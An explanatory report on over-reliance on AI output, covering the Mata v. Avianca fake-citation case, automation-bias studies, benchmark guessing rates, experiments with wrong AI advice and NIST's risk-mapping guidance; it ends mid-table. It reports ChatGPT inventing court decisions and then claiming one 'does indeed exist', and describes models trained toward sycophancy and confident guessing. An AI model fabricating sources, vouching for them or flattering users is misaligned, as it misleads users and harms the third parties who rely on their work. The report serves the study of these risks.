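# Mapping and Documenting the Risks of Over-Reliance on AI Output

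## What over-reliance is and how it leads to harm

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong, or giving AI a task it should not do. Researchers studied the same behaviour in pilots and ships' crews long before chatbots existed, and governments now list it among the risks that companies should look for when they build or use AI. A 2023 New York lawsuit shows it in unusual detail because the judge questioned those involved under oath about how it happened.

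Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did not know the relevant field of federal law, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine", for case law supporting his side. The chatbot generated excerpts from six court decisions that do not exist. Schwartz cited them in a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for style.

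Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz had looked for the full text of one of these decisions, *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it to the court anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw them, and when the court demanded copies, they submitted more text from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He based it on bad faith, including what the lawyers did after the warnings, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early. The over-reliance came earlier, when Schwartz made the more ordinary mistake of trusting ChatGPT about a case he could not find.

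Schwartz accepted output that was wrong. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) call under-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI-advised decisions. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include delegation in their definition of over-reliance. A manager who lets a chatbot choose which employee to dismiss may be over-relying on it even if its output contains nothing false.

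Judging each case by itself can give odd results. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and a person working alone is right half the time. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports that some automation researchers would call it appropriate for that person to follow the system every time. Yet the person would then accept a wrong answer about once in every hundred decisions. Schemmer and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. Nobody can spot random errors, so the best strategy is to follow the better performer. If errors are systematic, a person may learn to catch them, so it makes sense to look at each case. Over-reliance therefore describes what happened, and a careful person can sometimes over-rely on a system for good reasons.

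There is also some disagreement about whether over-reliance includes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway. For example, a radiologist might misread a scan and then see the AI make the same mistake. The traditional count, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of their studies, treats this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the radiologist relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The choice matters when measuring how much harm the AI added.

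### From autopilots to language models

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers on how people work with machines, described over-reliance on automation as "misuse" and neglect of it as "disuse". Disuse often began with false alarms, which led operators to ignore the system. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain. Abuse could promote both misuse and disuse, so whoever had designed an operator's job bore some of the responsibility for the operator's mistakes.

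Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of both failures. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. "Over-reliance" is now a clearer word than "misuse" for what happened on the ship, because AI guidance often uses "misuse" to mean malicious use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does so in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

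A ship's navigation system does one job, and the crew can check the ship's position by other means. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces fluent text on almost any subject, and an answer may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also consult these models about careers, relationships and ethics, where there may be no agreed correct answer to compare with the output. Defining over-reliance as "accepting wrong output" is hard to apply in those cases, so judging it depends more on whether the person should have delegated the decision at all.

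### Reliance and trust

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as behavior. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

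People can also rely on something they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found something similar in interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI's competence but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "I use it way more than I probably should," one of them said. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they suggest how trust could change while reliance does not. A more accurate model might earn more trust without changing how much people use it for convenience and privacy.

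In experiments, people's attitudes towards AI are loosely linked to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38 to 44 percent of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, whichever version they used. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision.

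Neither result shows whether people followed the AI when they should have. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about trust ratings in general, because a user can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not it is right. So a survey in which users say they are sceptical of a product is weak evidence that they check its output.

### Automation bias and confabulation

Automation bias is the human tendency to defer too much to automated systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The bias is a tendency and over-reliance is an act, and the act does not need the tendency. A clerk with ten seconds for each form may accept a wrong output without any special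 respect for machines. (Why people accept wrong output is a larger subject, and automation bias is only part of it.)

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment where participants wrote prescriptions using software that raised safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people who had no alerts. A chatbot's summary of a patient's records that left out an allergy would mislead its reader in the same way.

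Expertise gives some protection against over-reliance. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the AI, made its first ten suggestions correct to build credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice. They are still evidence against assuming that a specialist will catch the machine's mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

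*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that, unlike these experiments, used a language model. Physicians in the trial showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

Confabulation, unlike automation bias, is a fault in the output rather than in the person. NIST uses the term for false content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination, and for output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the model generated earlier. NIST traces confabulation to the way language models predict the next word or word fragment from statistical patterns in their training data, because a likely continuation can be false. The model may then generate reasoning or citations that appear to support the false answer.

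The invented *Varghese* decision had a citation, another case's docket number and the names of three real appeals judges, and it cited further decisions that did not exist either. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", but a reader had to know the law, or look the case up, to notice. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist". This easy check gave him almost no evidence, whereas a search of a legal database would have settled the matter.

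Over-reliance also covers wrong outputs that are not confabulations. Advice can be out of date, or correct for most people but wrong for the person asking.

### From a wrong output to a harmed person

The route to harm has four steps:

1. An output is wrong.
2. A user accepts it.
3. The user acts on it.
4. Someone suffers harm.

In the Avianca case, ChatGPT generated the false decisions, Schwartz accepted them, and he and LoDuca submitted them to the court. Castel then listed the resulting harms. Avianca's side had spent time and money exposing the fakes, and the court had lost time it needed for other work. Mata might have lost the chance to make arguments based on real precedents. The invented opinions could also have harmed the reputations of the judges named in them.

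Most of those people had never used ChatGPT. In medicine, too, over-reliance can harm people who did not use the tool, and the stakes are higher. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient information that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Real cases have already occurred with an older technology, the automated reading of heart tracings. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted an incorrect automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10 percent. The patients had probably never seen the automated reading and could not have checked it.

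The sequence from wrong output to harm can stop at any step. A user may believe a wrong answer but never need it, or a pharmacist may stop a bad prescription before the patient takes it. Counting injuries therefore leaves out many cases of over-reliance, including the near misses that developers could learn the most from. The order changes slightly when a user delegates a whole task, because the user has in effect accepted the output before it exists.

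### Risk, developers and deployers

A risk framework is a structured method for finding what could go wrong, judging how much it matters and deciding what to do. NIST's framework is voluntary, but some laws impose similar duties. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences.

The likelihood of harm depends on the rates at all four steps. In an invented example, a model gives wrong answers 4 percent of the time, users accept half of those, they act on half of what they accept, and one such action in ten does harm. That produces one harmful result per thousand answers. If a better model halves the error rate to 2 percent, but users stop checking and accept every wrong answer, the rate of harm stays the same as long as the other two rates do. NIST warns that people may come to over-rely on generative AI partly because it is becoming more reliable.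 Severity is a separate matter, since a harmful answer about a drug dose can do more damage than one about a restaurant.

NIST places over-reliance in a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which also includes emotional entanglement with AI systems.

Two kinds of organisation can act on the risk. A developer, called a "provider" in EU law, builds a model or an AI product. A deployer uses the product in its own work or service. A company that uses its own product is both. For example, a company that sells a tool for summarising medical records is a developer, and the hospital that installs it is a deployer.

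A developer can test how often its product is wrong but may have little idea what users do with an answer after copying it into a document. A deployer can see the work and the people doing it, but often doesn't know how the model fails. In the Avianca case, OpenAI could have measured how often ChatGPT invented legal citations. The law firm, which was the closest to a deployer, could have known that LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

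## Why people accept wrong output

Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine helps explain why he cited a case he could not find. If it were one, any case it returned would have to exist somewhere, and a failed lookup would only suggest that the firm's database was incomplete.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as the result of three estimates a user makes: how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the user is to be right without it, and how much a mistake would matter. People seldom make these estimates consciously. Over-reliance becomes more likely when the AI seems better than it is, when users doubt themselves, or when a mistake seems unlikely to matter much.

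People accept wrong output because of the model, the product and their own situation. In this account, a model's language mainly makes the AI seem more likely to be right. A product's design can do the same and can also make mistakes seem less serious. The user's situation affects their self-confidence and their sense of what is at stake. Developers can retrain a model or redesign a screen, but they have less control over the user's situation. They cannot, for example, give a hospital's night staff more time.

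### Fluent, confident and flattering models

In human writing, detail is some evidence of knowledge, because a person who gives a docket number has usually looked it up. A language model can generate a docket number as easily as any other text, so the same detail from a model is much weaker evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, structured answers and an assertive tone among the ways models imitate experts. Follow-up questions and expressions of empathy can also make a model seem more competent and trustworthy.

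People read an unhedged statement as a confident one, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, so a model can seem certain without claiming to be. "The last train leaves at 23:40" sounds equally confident whether it comes from a timetable or a guess. Training may be part of the reason models sound confident. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Developers also use these ratings to build reward models, which score answers automatically during training and tend to favour certainty over accuracy.

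Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, can also make users too confident in their own views. Suppose a manager is 70 percent sure that a contract allows early termination and asks for a second opinion. A good adviser might agree with 90 percent of correct views and 20 percent of wrong ones, so the adviser's agreement should make the manager 91 percent sure. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with 95 percent of correct views and 90 percent of wrong ones, so its agreement should make the manager only 71 percent sure. A manager who gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the adviser's will be far too confident.

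Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such agreement can create a loop in which users stop questioning beliefs that a model keeps confirming. They also cite evidence that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic. Sycophancy is therefore a plausible cause of over-reliance, but they do not estimate how many more wrong answers people accept because of it.

### How often models guess

Confident language would do less damage if models declined to answer whenever they lacked the answer. Current models differ widely in this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, includes what the firm calls a "hallucination rate". It is easier to understand as a guessing rate:

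guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it can be high for a model that is usually right. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59 percent, it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares some of these models with Claude Fable 5.2, which answered the most questions correctly.

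| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Figures marked "about" are calculations from the firm's published scores. Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 5.5, even though its guessing rate was higher. Per hundred questions, Fable gave 31 more correct answers than Argon and about ten more wrong ones. Argon left roughly half the questions without a full answer. Users who can check answers may do better with Fable, but those who accept answers unchecked may be safer with Argon, at least where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

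Newer models do not always guess less. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded guessing rates of 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate was 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 percent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. The firm has since removed questions that no longer separated the models because they had become too easy, and this lowered most models' scores. People ask chatbots many easy questions, and they also ask for drafts and plans, which a test of factual recall does not cover.

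### Products that hide doubt

A product could offset a model's confident tone by showing how likely an answer is to be wrong. Whether it does so affects how much people over-rely on it, as Ibrahim and colleagues report, but reliable estimates are harder to produce for language models than for older predictive systems. An older system might give one label, such as "fraud", with one probability. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and the model's next-word probabilities do not measure whether each claim is true. (Whether wording such as "I'm not sure" reduces over-reliance is a question for a later section.)

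Design also affects how much seems to be at stake. An interface with no pause for checking can encourage over-reliance because it gives the impression that nobody needs to check. Employers can give the same impression by treating a system as authoritative. If a bank's software fills in the risk category on a loan form and offers only a "Continue" button, a clerk may reasonably conclude that the bank does not expect a review, even if the clerk's view of the AI has not changed.

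Smaller features can make a product seem human. Ibrahim and colleagues mention typing indicators and text that appears word by word. A developer may add these to make waiting more pleasant, without considering their effect on reliance.

### Users who lack time or knowledge

Checking output takes time and attention, and when a task demands more of these than users can give, they may accept the output by default. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite evidence that over-reliance is greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

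Expertise gave the radiologists in Dratsch's study only partial protection, even though experts are more likely to know the right answer and can check an output faster. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that skilled professionals may accept plausible errors because they lack the time to evaluate the output or because nobody has taught them where the system tends to fail. An excellent tax lawyer, for example, can know little about how a language model handles tax law.

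Experience with AI can mislead people too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which users had trouble predicting where a model would fail from where it had succeeded. Human colleagues are easier to predict, because someone who can explain a difficult statute can usually quote it accurately. A language model might explain the statute well and then invent a subsection. A user who has seen twenty good explanations may also trust the model's quotations, although good explanations are weak evidence that the quotations are accurate.

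### Five experiments with wrong advice

The causes described so far come mostly from a review of other research. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested directly what happens when people can consult an AI that is almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers.

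In each experiment, a random subset of participants had access to the AI's advice. The first experiment used the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The other four used answers the model had generated earlier. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned money for accuracy; the percentages below exclude them.

| Experiment | All participants | Declined to answer: without AI, with AI | Correct: without AI, with AI |
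|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36%, 6% | — |
| 1b | 310 | 44%, 3% | — |
| 2 | 812 | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 3 | 843 | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 4 | 853 | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 percent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. These figures are all in the research, but they describe different people. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, which had the largest gap of the five experiments. The accuracy figures combine the unpaid participants in experiments 2 to 4. The confidence figures come only from unpaid participants in experiment 2, where the share declining to answer fell from 17 to 1 percent. Each comparison is also between separate groups, so the accuracy figures don't show the same people getting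 worse from one test to another.

The direction is the same in every experiment, though. In the test of accuracy, people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. The AI therefore replaced correct answers that some of them would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Because people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, the difference of about 18 percentage points is a fair estimate of how much the advice reduced accuracy in this test.

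Participants may have copied the AI nearly every time. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7 and 11 percent, and someone who copied every stored answer would have scored between 6 and 11 percent on average. Copying would have earned some points because one of the three stored answers about the turtle was "green", which the scoring key accepts. Another stored answer described a team's uniform as white with dark blue trim. The key accepts "white", so the average score from copying depends on how the researchers marked that answer.

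Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. Paid participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering earned money on average if they had more than a 50 percent chance of being right. In experiment 4, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 7 to 14 percent, and the share of questions they declined from 1 to 7 percent. In experiment 2, payment made people ask for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Paid participants with AI in that experiment reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering looked sensible to them, but they were right 17 percent of the time. Their main mistake was to overestimate how likely the answer was to be correct, and payment did little to change that.

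Experiment 4 also tested showing the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine may show an AI summary above its results. People declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to ask for advice. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI advice may be riskier than ordinary search because it gives a single decisive answer, whereas a list of results might include sources that disagree.

Other research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues makes the result more surprising. People usually give too little weight to advice from others, moving their answers only about a third of the way towards it when moving halfway would be more accurate. But experiments by Shaw and Nave, also from 2026, found the same combination of lower accuracy and higher confidence when people consulted an AI that made errors. People could trust AI more than other sources of advice, a ready answer could make committing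 feel easier, or fluent text could end deliberation before doubts arise. Marcoccia and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### What the film questions can show about ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable in this study, but the participants may still have delegated sensibly, because they did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. If chatbots had mostly given them correct answers in the past, it was reasonable to trust one about a film, even though doing so led to wrong answers here. Schemmer and colleagues' distinction applies again, since someone can over-rely without being careless.

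The experiments show that people failed to notice when they had reached a kind of question that the AI handled badly, and nothing in the wording of the answers indicated it. The effect appeared for both well-known and obscure films, which suggests that familiarity with the subject offers little protection. This evidence is only tentative, because someone who has seen *Bend It Like Beckham* may still not remember the team's colours.

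The experiments cannot show how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. Most chatbot answers are not wrong by design, and people may care more about getting a tax return right than a question about a cartoon turtle. They can also look things up, and the researchers did not record whether participants did so. Stronger models would have given better advice. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three often answered correctly, although each got the question about the car a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

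### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Usually correct advice creates a different problem. Suppose an uncaught error costs a user an hour of work, and a check takes three minutes and always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile only if

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

which here means an error rate above 5 percent. If the system is wrong a fifth of the time, each three-minute check saves 12 minutes on average. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, a check saves 36 seconds, and a sensible user stops checking. The user then accepts every error that remains. Fewer errors may still mean less harm overall, but the share that users catch has fallen to zero.

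People may check AI output too little when a mistake would mostly harm someone else. A wrong drug dose might take up some of the doctor's time but harm the patient far more. A doctor who considers only their own time will stop checking too early.

Rare errors also give users little chance to learn that a system makes mistakes. Someone who carefully checks 20 outputs from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of finding no errors, assuming errors are independent. The same 20 checks on a system that is wrong 20 percent of the time would almost certainly expose a problem. After 20 clean checks, a user may conclude that the system does not make mistakes, at least on this kind of work.

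However, errors are not spread evenly. A model may be right about nearly everything a user normally asks but much less reliable on one unusual question, which could be the one where the user most needs help and has the least knowledge to judge the answer. If the model guesses, it will respond in the same tone as in its other answers.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more capable, its outputs become more convincing, even when they are wrong. Where an early chatbot might have cited a court that does not exist, a better one might cite a real case for a point the judge never decided. A reader would have to open the judgment to find out.

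This is mostly an argument from incentives and probability. Older research on automation supports part of it, finding that people check a system's output less closely as they come to trust it. To test it with language models, researchers would need to vary the error rate and compare the share of wrong outputs that people accept. At an error rate of 1 percent, they would need about 10,000 judgements to see how people respond to 100 errors. Experimenters usually make their AI wrong much more often than that, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

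## How the NIST framework asks developers to map reliance risks

People over-rely on AI partly because of how a product looks and how little time they have, and a developer who tests only the model will miss both causes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provides a method for examining more than the model. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after public drafts and workshops, according to the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

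Congress directed NIST to develop the framework in a 2020 law, but its use is voluntary. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suited to any sector and any use. The developer of a tool that summarises medical records therefore works from the same text as the developer of a chess tutor, and has to decide how it applies to the doctors who will read the summaries.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, division of responsibility and attitude to risk. Map covers the system's purpose, users, setting and possible harms. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks. The *Core* allows any order but says most organisations would start with Map once Govern is in place, because Measure and Manage build on Map. For example, if an organisation doesn't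 record that doctors will read an AI tool's summaries at the end of a night shift, it is unlikely to test the tool on tired doctors.

The framework names results and mostly leaves the method open. For methods, NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested steps and questions to document. Organisations may borrow as many or as few of these as they like, and NIST warns against treating the Playbook as a checklist. (Microsoft has written questions of its own for product teams, which the next section covers.)

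### What users expect and what the system cannot do

Map 1.1 concerns the system's purpose, the settings where people will use it, the types of users and their expectations. Expectations matter because people look for the mistakes they think possible, and Schwartz was not looking for invented cases. A doctor who expects a summary to be complete may conclude that a patient has no allergies because the summary lists none.

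To find this out, the developer of the summary tool could interview doctors and watch some of them work. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, suggests deciding whether the system will support human decisions or replace them, examining how changes in its performance affect later decisions, and asking whether a solution without AI would be more trustworthy.

The resulting record describes the users, their tasks and the assumptions behind the design. The design may assume, for example, that doctors will open the patient's original file before prescribing. Once that assumption is written down, somebody can test it. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI also suggests documenting observed patterns of use. If doctors paste summaries straight into referral letters, the record should include that, even if the developer didn't intend it.

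Map 2.2 concerns the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. The developer needs to find out where the tool fails, perhaps on scanned handwriting or rare diseases, and what doctors do with its summaries. Testing the model alone can show only where it fails. To study how doctors use the summaries, the Playbook text reproduced on myctrl.tools suggests testing people and the AI together under realistic conditions and documenting the results. It also suggests listing settings outside the intended use.

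NIST wants this documentation to be good enough to help people make decisions. For example, a doctor who knows that a tool often misses allergies recorded only in scanned letters can check those letters in a minute or two. A general warning that the tool can make mistakes wouldn't help the doctor work out where to look.

### What errors cost and who will catch them

For Map 3.2, a developer examines the costs of expected or actual errors, financial or otherwise, and relates them to the risk the organisation is willing to accept. A wrong appointment date might require a phone call, whereas a missing allergy could kill somebody. The developer lists the types of error, their consequences and who bears them. This list can show where users have too little incentive to check the output because somebody else bears the harm.

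Map 3.2 also covers costs that arise from how the system functions, so developers could reasonably include the time doctors spend checking correct summaries. A tool that saves five minutes of reading but needs six minutes of checking wastes a minute of the doctor's time even if it never makes a mistake. Doctors using such a tool would probably skip the check.

Map 3.4 concerns the proficiency of the people who operate the system. The developer has to work out what users must know about the tool, in addition to their medical expertise, and whether real users know it. The Playbook text at myctrl.tools suggests setting proficiency standards for the proposed setting, distinguishing the human roles involved and declaring features that may affect people's decisions. For the summary tool, the record might contain a standard such as "finds eight of ten planted omissions", along with the results of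 doctors who took the test, which would be stronger evidence than a certificate of attendance at a training session.

Under Map 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. The developer investigates who will review the output, when, with how much time and with what power to reject it. Assessment is important because, without it, a rule that achieves nothing can look adequate. In the Avianca case, LoDuca signed without reading the cases, which would have satisfied a rule that a second lawyer signs every brief.

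The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, summarized Playbook steps in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. One step, listed under Map 2.3, is to work with experts in the field on oversight tasks while accounting for cognitive bias. A record for Map 3.5 that follows this advice would describe the reviewer's job and the reasons the reviewer might approve a bad summary.

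### How likely each harm is

In Map 5.1, the developer builds on the earlier work to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, beneficial or harmful. These estimates are based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The developer records each impact with its estimates and, ideally, the supporting evidence.

An estimate based only on the model's error rate could be far off. If 20 in every 1,000 summaries omit something important, doctors who catch nine in ten omissions will miss two, and doctors who catch one in ten will miss 18.

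Incident reports help show that a type of harm can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because unnoticed errors go unreported. NIST concedes that the scale and impact of confabulations are difficult to estimate, given how many uses generative AI has.

A developer may have no sound basis for an estimate. NIST intends Map to inform an initial decision about whether to go ahead, and the Playbook suggests considering a "no-go" where mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult. Under that advice, a developer that has no idea how doctors will use the summaries has a reason to hold the product back.

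### The Human-AI Configuration category

None of these six Map items mentions over-reliance by name, but the July 2024 guidance, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, does. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. This one describes 12 risks and includes over-reliance under the seventh, Human-AI Configuration.

NIST defines "Human-AI Configuration" as arrangements or interactions that can lead a person to treat an AI system as human, or to experience "algorithmic aversion", automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement. Algorithmic aversion is a reluctance to use AI, and it can cause under-reliance. The category therefore includes both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a measure that reduces one may increase the other. For example, a prominent warning might make doctors check more AI summaries but also ignore more correct ones. If a developer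 records only that it "addressed Human-AI Configuration", readers can't tell which problem it worked on.

NIST lists confabulation separately from Human-AI Configuration, although it notes that automation bias can make confabulation worse. In a footnote, NIST offers an optional grouping that treats confabulation as a technical risk and places Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". That heading poorly describes a tired doctor who trusts a bad summary. If two teams divided the work this way, each might leave it to the other to address cases where users trust confabulated output.

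The profile then suggests 212 actions and tags each with the risks it addresses. Fifty-eight carry the Human-AI Configuration tag, but several of these have little connection to reliance, such as documenting the instructions given to data annotators, so developers have to pick out the relevant actions themselves. Only two of the 212 actions use the term "over-reliance", and they apply it to third-party data and quantitative metrics. A list of factors for sorting systems into risk tiers includes algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement but not over-reliance or automation bias.

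### Actions that bear on reliance

Action MP-3.4-006, the sixth under Map 3.4, suggests involving end users and operators in prototyping and testing, in scenarios that include crises and ethically sensitive situations. Crisis scenarios are useful because people have less time to check the output. However, NIST does not mention showing testers wrong output. A developer who shows doctors only correct summaries will learn whether they like the tool, but not whether they over-rely on it.

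MP-3.4-005 suggests continually tracking the outcomes of human-AI arrangements. For the summary tool, the outcome is the doctor's decision, which depends on both the doctor and the summary. A neighbouring action recommends testing human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. Both tests are useful, but neither predicts how the pair will perform. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time and a model that is right 95 percent of the time could do better together than either does alone, or worse, depending on whether the doctor corrects the model's mistakes or adopts them.

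MS-2.5-001, from the Measure function, warns against extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests. NIST gives the example of professional licensing exams, where a good score does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession. The warning also applies to tests of reliance. If 20 enthusiastic doctors caught most of a tool's errors in a quiet room, that would not show how well other doctors would catch them on a busy ward. A useful record would state who took part, how much time they had and how often the tool was wrong.

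In MS-2.5-004, NIST suggests that developers record human-like features of an interface, such as human images and mentions of feelings. It does not ask them to remove these features or measure their effects, but the record would be a sensible starting point for an experiment. If the summary tool introduces itself as "your colleague Sam", the developer could compare how many wrong summaries doctors accept with and without that introduction.

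The profile treats disclosure more cautiously. MP-5.1-003 suggests that developers *consider* telling end users about the use of generative AI, given the purpose, the audience, the risk and how often the notice would appear. Disclosure can help, because a doctor who believes a colleague wrote a summary has no reason to look for a model's typical mistakes. But it has limits. Schwartz knew he was using ChatGPT and still lacked an accurate idea of what it does.

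User instructions could fill that gap, and MS-2.8-004 suggests testing with users whether the instructions are adequate, but NIST does not define "adequate." A developer could ask doctors whether they understood the instruction to check allergies against the original record, or watch whether they follow it. Watching is the better test because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

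Some of the most relevant actions lack the Human-AI Configuration tag. One is MS-2.5-003, a suggested action to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. This check would have exposed the *Varghese* decision, but NIST tags it only as confabulation, so anyone who filters the list by Human-AI Configuration will not see it.

### The emphasis on provenance

An obvious complaint about the profile is that too many of its actions concern provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how people or software have changed it. Provenance is a major concern with deepfakes but a smaller one with over-reliance, because a reader can know which model wrote a summary without knowing whether the summary is right.

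The complaint is only partly fair to the document as a whole. The word appears in 36 of the 212 actions, or 17 percent, and in seven of the 58 tagged Human-AI Configuration. The complaint is fairer for the Map items that matter most for reliance.

| Map item | Actions in the profile | Actions wholly or partly about provenance or content transparency |
|---|---|---|
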